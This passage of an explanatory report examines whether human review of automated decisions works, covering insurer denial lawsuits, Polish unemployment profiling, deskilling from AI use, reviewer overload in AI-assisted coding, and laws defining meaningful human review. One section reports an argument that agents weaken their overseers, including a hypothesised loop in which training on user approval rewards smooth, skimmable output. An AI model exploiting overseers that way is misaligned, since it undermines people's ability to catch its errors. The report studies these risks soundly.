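| Decided so far | Part of the case can proceed | Contract claims can proceed, and the company must hand over more documents |
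| Still open | Whether the process was lawful | Whether the tool makes coverage decisions |

In March 2025, the judge in the California case against Cigna ruled that the plaintiffs hadn't alleged enough facts to support their claims for denied benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News reported that he also dismissed three plaintiffs' claims because, by Cigna's account, PxDx had not processed their bills. He let other claims proceed. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

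In the UnitedHealth case, the surviving claims depend on the company's promise in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to produce records on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines the staff who make care recommendations. Those records could show whether reviewers were free to disagree with the tool. In May, Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class status, with trial planned for December 2027. In September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended one deadline and asked for proposals on the others, so these dates may change. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group continues to deny the allegations.

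### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

The Polish employment service is an older example with a recorded override rate. From 2014, its advisers asked each unemployed person a set of questions, and software used the answers to assign the person to one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could get, and people in the third profile received very little.

In *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report for the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon Foundation, Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz examined software used to profile unemployed people. Advisers changed the profile the software chose in only 0.58% of cases. Explanations included lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the software was objective.

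That rate limits how many errors the advisers can have corrected. In 10,000 cases, they would have made 58 changes. Nobody seems to have measured the software's error rate, but if it put 5% of people in the wrong profile, it made 500 errors in those cases, and the advisers corrected at most 12% of them, even if every change was right. If the error rate was 0.5%, there were 50 errors, and the advisers could have corrected them all. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the government abolished the system the following year.

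### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system causes harm, people tend to blame the human operator closest to it, even if she had little power to prevent the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

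One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel led operators to think a relief valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although others had designed the panel.

The letter that rejected van Terheyden's claim carried a medical director's name. Other people had written the list of approved pairs, built the software, cleared the process with the legal department and sent doctors monthly scorecards of the cases they had handled. A patient reading the letter will naturally blame the doctor who signed it.

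Elish's idea doesn't excuse every reviewer, though. A doctor who is free to open a file and spend ten minutes on it has real control, and she shares responsibility if she chooses not to. A reviewer's responsibility depends on what would have happened to her if she had slowed down. An approval log can help establish this only if it also records how many cases she had that day, how long she spent on each, and what target her manager had set.

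### Skills that fade with AI use

A reviewer with enough time and authority can still fail if she can no longer recognise a good decision. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. It compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some in the three months before the AI was introduced and some in the three months after.

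Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could also explain the drop. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Even with the AI's help, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower rate than without it in the first period, which suggests some such change. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. Some doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight something, a habit that might disappear after a few weeks without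 it.

Later work has looked at people who are still learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 software developers were randomly assigned to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those who had used the AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. This is more relevant to Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators, but the experiment covered a single short task, and people who use AI for months may learn differently.

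An employer could protect its recruiters' skills by having them assess some résumés without seeing the scores. Doing this one day a month would take about 5% of their working time. If some of those résumés had known answers, the employer could also check whether the recruiters' judgement was getting worse.

### Whether AI agents weaken their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make all of this worse, a position they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who delegates work to an agent gets less practice at it and loses track of what is happening. The agent also produces plans, actions and explanations faster than she can read them, so she relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. By the time the agent makes a serious mistake, she is poorly prepared to catch it.

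The most original part of the argument is a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on whether users approve of the agents' work. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even harder. This could happen even if no developer intends it.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because reviewers need the same fading skills to evaluate them. Besides unaided practice, they propose regular breaks, rotating people between tasks, and not letting anyone approve an action they benefit from. They acknowledge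 that tracking how reviewers behave is a form of workplace surveillance.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for its central claim is thin. Some of it is developers' own accounts of how dull the work has become. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show that these people would be worse at reviewing an agent's work a year later. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as a possibility and don't report a case of it happening.

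### Twice the code and no more reversals

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test, tracking 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed code changes per engineer. Changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

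The number of changes at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per person doubled. The company coped mainly by relying on AI reviewers.

| Share of code changes | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Despite this, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. If human oversight had collapsed and nothing had replaced it, developers would probably have had to undo a growing share of their work. He and colleagues see the decline in reversals as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

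The reversal rate can miss many defects, however, because developers reverse a change only if someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. If 2% of changes are defective and people notice and reverse a quarter of those, the reversal rate is 0.5%. If the defect rate doubles to 4% but people notice and reverse only an eighth of the defective changes because fewer people read the code, the reversal rate is still 0.5%.

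Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. He and colleagues can't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones from AI-written code, although developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reversals are also a poor measure of whether developers will be able to understand working code later.

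The results fit a shortage of time better than a loss of skill. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. She seems to have done the same amount of careful reviewing as before and approved the extra changes without it. After adjustment for size and author, changes labelled as AI-written even received about 9% more human comments than others.

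Human review of code has also declined. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that AI-assisted changes were typically less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on code in early 2024. The figure for changes without detectable AI use was 46%, so AI authorship can't be the only reason for the decline.

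A company could test Mitchell and colleagues' claim directly by giving the same reviewers work with planted errors every few months, with no time limit. If they still catch as many as before, they need a smaller workload; if they catch fewer, they also need practice without the AI.

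## What the law counts as human review

Under some laws, a genuine human decision can put an employer outside a rule's scope or exempt a publisher from labelling a text. Other laws require employers to give rejected applicants a human review on request, or software suppliers to make human oversight possible. The legal tests for human review mostly concern the reviewer's knowledge, authority and conduct.

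### Decisions based solely on software

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An organisation can still automate such decisions if a contract makes it necessary, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

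Under 2018 guidelines from European privacy regulators, an employer can't escape the GDPR's rule on "solely" automated decisions just by having someone click "approve". A reviewer counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have had to ask the bank to explain the score, which only SCHUFA could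 do.

A company that sells résumé scores could be in SCHUFA's position if recruiters nearly always follow the scores, as participants in the University of Washington experiment did with severely biased recommendations. The Court did not say how often people must follow a score for the ruling to apply. People who review an accurate model will also follow it most of the time, so the ruling can give an applicant Article 22's protection even where relying on the score is reasonable.

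The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone, with stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards apply if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers can decide by regulation whether involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case.

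The UK safeguards apply only when a decision lacks meaningful human involvement, so an employer that wants to avoid them has a reason to describe its recruiter's involvement as meaningful. The test also does little about omissions in AI summaries. If a caseworker carefully weighs an asylum claim using a summary that leaves out something the applicant said, the law still counts the decision as made by a person.

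California's test is more precise. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, the state's rules apply from 1 January 2027 to software that makes significant decisions without human involvement. A recruiter's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. If nobody meets this test, the business generally must let people opt out of the software or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Hiring software is exempt from that requirement if the employer uses it solely to assess how well people can do the job, and it works without unlawfully discriminating.

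The Californian test sets no minimum review time. A recruiter who opens each résumé and spends 30 seconds on it might pass, unless a regulator or court decides that nobody can analyse a résumé that fast. The rules also cover only businesses that handle a lot of personal data or are fairly large, for example those with annual revenue above roughly $28 million.

### The AI Act's duty to make oversight possible

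Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support.

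These provisions deal well with what a reviewer knows and may do, but less well with whether she will disagree with the system. Awareness of automation bias is a weak protection, since flawed suggestions misled even physicians trained in AI. Warnings about particular cases helped physicians, but Article 14 doesn't require anything so specific. A supplier might try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual, and no regulator has yet had to decide whether that is enough.

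The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This should reduce wrongful identifications as long as the two people don't make the same mistake.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU had planned to start them in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

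### When AI-written text needs a label

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required organisations to disclose when AI generated or altered a text they publish to inform the public on a matter of public interest. They don't have to disclose this if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) explain these terms, though they aren't binding and only the EU Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The guidelines treat a text as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of people can read it. The rule therefore doesn't cover internal memos or a chatbot's news summary that only the user who asked for it can see. Public services, health and consumer safety are matters of public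 interest, so an EU agency that issued the heating-grant notice or the one about vapes would have to label or review it.

Under the guidelines, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks its facts. Editorial control means that an editor, or someone in a similar role, uses real authority to approve, change or reject the text based on its substance, including its facts and sources.

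| What happens before publication | Exempt from labelling? |
|---|---|
| An official approves AI-generated safety warnings, and the agency takes responsibility | Yes |
| A person reviews an AI-supported translation of an article | Yes |
| A second AI system edits articles, and a person checks the grammar | No |
| An editor approves a text without engaging with its content | No |
| The publisher has an editorial policy, but nobody reviews the text | No |

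The first row presumably applies only if the official does more than sign. If EU law had applied to South Africa's draft AI policy, the Cabinet's two approvals would probably not have exempted it, because apparently nobody had looked up the references.

The guidelines don't specify how many facts the reviewer must check. An editor who looks up three claims out of ten has done some fact-checking but could easily miss a false one. Their definition of review doesn't mention omissions either, such as the pensioner exemption left out of the heating-grant notice.

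Any substantive AI intervention after the review voids the exemption. The plain-language tool changed "you may qualify" to "you qualify" in the heating-grant notice, so the housing department would have to review the notice again or label it. The same applies to the Polish translation.

The guidelines are less clear about small changes. Under them, any text that AI has reformulated after sign-off counts as AI-generated, but the exemption lapses only after a substantive intervention. An AI tool that only corrects commas is probably harmless, although deciding whether a change is substantive also takes a person's time. A web editor who changes "may qualify" to "qualify" by hand doesn't trigger this provision, even though readers see the same false statement as if AI had made the change. A publishing system that compares the final text with the approved version would catch both AI and manual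 changes.

The person or organisation with editorial responsibility must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The guidelines recommend publishing their identity and contact details where readers can easily find them, so a reader who spots an error knows whom to contact.

Article 50(4) doesn't require a text to be true. An agency can publish an unchecked notice and comply by labelling it. The rule may still be useful when there isn't enough time to check everything. Editors at the council described earlier could properly check only about 25 of 60 daily notices. An EU agency in that position could label the other 35, which would be more honest than skimming all 60 and publishing them as reviewed.

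National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Publishers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Those that don't must show compliance in some other way and may get more requests for information.

### Colorado's presumption that a score had influence

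From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will require an employer to prove that its recruiter didn't just follow the software. The law covers decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and public benefits, among others, when software output "materially influences" them. This means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

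The state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that define when software has a material influence on a decision. The rules presume that it did if it ranked, scored, classified or recommended a person and the employer looked at the result before or during the decision (adopted text quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*).

The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the output and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. It can also point out that the decision differed from the output. In the rules' example, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager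 just hires the first person on a ranked list.

An August draft applied the presumption only if the outcome was consistent with the output, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The adopted rules instead list an inconsistent decision as evidence for the employer. An override suggests that the score didn't settle the case, but a wrong override suggests this as strongly as a correct one, so an employer could build a record of independence by encouraging recruiters to change a few scores at random.

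A verdict that the recruiter writes down before she sees the score would be a more useful record, because it would help show that she reviewed the applicant independently.

But a score may still influence an independent review. An employer could probably rebut the presumption if its recruiters had as much evidence and freedom as the Greek teachers in the marking experiment. Yet those teachers only partly corrected the wrong marks they saw. To measure a score's influence, an employer would have to compare decisions made with and without it, ideally on randomly chosen cases.

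The employer will find the presumption hardest to rebut for people whose files nobody opened, such as the 440 of 500 applicants in the earlier example who never reached the recruiter. It can't show that anyone independently reviewed them, and under the statute, ranking applicants or constraining a decision counts as influencing it. If the software removed those applicants or ranked them below others, they would probably all have rights under the law.

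Software that only summarises or organises information for a person is largely exempt. If a benefits officer missed a crucial fact because they relied on an AI summary, the applicant might therefore have no right to a disclosure or a review under this law. The law would probably not cover either of the insurance disputes described earlier, because it exempts most organisations regulated under health-privacy law and many insurers, except when they act as employers.

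### Review at the applicant's request

An employer covered by the Colorado law must send a rejected applicant a plain explanation of the software's role within 30 days. The applicant can then ask for *meaningful human review*. The employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, according to Staney.

The statute requires a trained reviewer who can change the decision, considers the available primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the software's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind its output. Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the review, so the reviewer can't have a model summarise the résumé or draft the reasons for the decision.

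That bar prevents new AI advice from influencing the review, but it doesn't hide the original score. The reviewer may well see the score, because she has to understand the output she is reviewing. An employer that wants a fresh judgement could have her read the résumé before she sees the score.

The right has other limits. It applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the statute doesn't require employers to correct scores or predictions. If the model misread a date and credited an applicant with six months' experience instead of six years, she can ask the employer to correct the date, but she has no wrong fact to correct if the model gave her a lower score because of her name.

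Contestability's *Making review rights usable* presents a comment that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed on the draft rules. Thornhill argues that people need to be able to identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. The statute requires the employer to describe the software's role and, on request, the categories and sources of the data it used. An applicant learns much less from "we used your employment history" than from "we counted six months of experience", which she could correct at once if it were wrong.

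### Whether Colorado can enforce the law yet

Enforcement partly depends on a federal court. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's earlier AI law, which SB 26-189 replaced. On 27 April 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI 28 days to request a preliminary injunction, counted from the final adoption of rules under the earlier law or any replacement. The order prohibits enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) adds that violations up to that date are protected from penalties and investigation.

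It is less clear whom the hold protects. Both of those accounts describe a hold on the whole law, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce it against xAI. The order also predates SB 26-189, and its reference to replacement laws concerns xAI's deadline. Staney takes the hold to cover the new act, but an employer other than xAI would be relying on that interpretation.

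Staney reported on 3 December that the rules were adopted but not yet final. If the adoption on 19 November counts as final, xAI has to file by 17 December. Either way, the act's start date remains 1 January 2027.

The attorney general's department has also promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a promise doesn't bind anyone later, and asks for at least a year to comply. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and employers usually get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement. Rejected applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law.

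### Whether oversight laws make bad tools acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that laws like these can do harm. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, although research suggests that people mostly can't do this well. He also argues that the policies make tools look safe, which helps governments adopt tools they would otherwise have to justify more thoroughly. If such a tool causes harm, its maker and the agency can blame the person who was supposed to oversee it.

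In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a proprietary risk score at sentencing. It required written warnings about the score's limitations and relied on judges to use their own discretion. The court therefore allowed the tool without establishing that judges could recognise a wrong score.

Green's first point doesn't apply to all reviewers. Hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected many wrong scores because they had heard the allegations and could open the records. But a law that requires a reviewer doesn't by itself give her that evidence. The second point is harder to test, since nobody knows which tools governments would have rejected if they couldn't have promised human oversight. The Polish case is at least consistent with it. Advisers there had the formal power to change a profile, which made the system look supervised, but they hardly ever used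 it.

Supporters of human review often reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price identify nine roles a person might have in an automated system, including correcting errors. If lawmakers don't specify which role they want a reviewer to fill, the reviewer may be unable to fill any of them.

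One of these purposes is *contestability*, the ability to challenge a decision and get it changed. This is a strong reply to Green because the affected person can supply what the system missed, such as the job the model misread or the testimony on page 38. But this argument supports a well-informed appeal much more than it supports a recruiter approving 340 rejections. Contestability also requires an explanation specific enough to dispute. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU Court of Justice held that people are entitled to learn which procedure and principles were actually applied to their data in an automated decision.

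Another reply appeals to dignity. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, people who judge others should be liable to judgement themselves. Unlike a machine, a human judge could one day stand trial. On this view, a person may deserve a human decision even if the software is more accurate. But dignity also requires the reviewer's attention, and a patient whose claim gets 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time has hardly had a human decision, even if the doctor signed the letter.

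Review can also give someone responsibility for the result. That responsibility may fall on a junior reviewer with little power, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. Colorado's law partly avoids this problem by having courts divide fault in discrimination cases between the software's developer and the organisation using it. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination onto the other. Article 50(4) similarly requires someone to hold legal responsibility for the publication, which could be the publishing company.

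Finally, people may regard a decision as fairer if a person was involved. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, which reports two experiments with 7,651 participants. Participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation.

Participants considered decisions by the algorithm alone less fair than human decisions. On average, adding a human reviewer eliminated this difference, even when the reviewer barely scrutinised the recommendation. It eliminated the difference among White and conservative participants but only reduced it among Black liberals.

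These results support the claim that human review makes decisions more acceptable, but they also support Green's argument. If people consider a cursory review about as fair as a careful one, a court or agency can gain public acceptance without paying for careful review. Chen and colleagues call this risk "human-washing". Their participants judged other people's cases, and people who have lost their own case may look more closely at how it was reviewed. Still, public opinion seems unlikely to reveal weak review unless people learn how well it works.

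### Which rules ask for evidence that review works

The rules differ in how much an organisation must show about its reviewers, but none requires it to measure how many errors the reviewers catch.

| Rule | What makes the review count | What the organisation must show | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Authority, competence and attention to all relevant data, under regulators' guidelines | That it complies, with no set test of reviewers | In force since 2018 |
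| UK rules | "Meaningful" involvement | That it complies, with no set test of reviewers | In force since February 2026 |
| California | Understanding, analysis and authority | That the person meets these conditions | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to understand, override and stop the system | The supplier's assessment of the oversight measures needed | Applies to hiring from 2 December 2027 |
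| AI Act, Article 50(4) | A substantive check that includes fact-checking, and editorial responsibility | Compliance, through the code of practice or otherwise | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Colorado, rebutting the presumption | Independent review with enough time, authority and expertise | Evidence about the person who decided | Law starts 1 January 2027; rules adopted but not final; enforcement on hold, though its scope is unclear |
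| Colorado, review on request | A trained reviewer with authority and primary evidence, without AI help | Records that demonstrate compliance, kept for three years | Same as above |

Colorado comes closest, because an employer that relies on its recruiter's judgement has to produce evidence about how she reached it. Evidence of how much time and authority reviewers had would have exposed much of what went wrong at Cigna and in Poland, but it shows little about accuracy. Two employers could both give trained recruiters ten minutes per résumé and full authority to disagree with the model. Their reviews would look equally meaningful on paper even if one group corrected 60% of the model's wrong scores and the other corrected 10%.

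An employer could find out which group it has by planting known errors among real cases. Lawmakers may be reluctant to require this because it costs money and experts can disagree about which score is right. A small employer with one vacancy a year couldn't plant enough errors to learn much. A supplier could test its software with recruiters from many employers, although the results wouldn't show how a particular employer's workload affects its staff.

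Unless it is required to test its human review, an organisation may prefer not to know how well the review works. A test showing that its recruiters miss 80% of unfairly low scores could become evidence against it in a discrimination case, while a log of approvals without such a test can make the review look better than it is. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned human oversight would work. The public could then review that evidence and reject the proposal. Under most of the rules in the table, an organisation can start using a tool without doing this, and has to defend the quality of its review only if a regulator, a court or an affected person asks.
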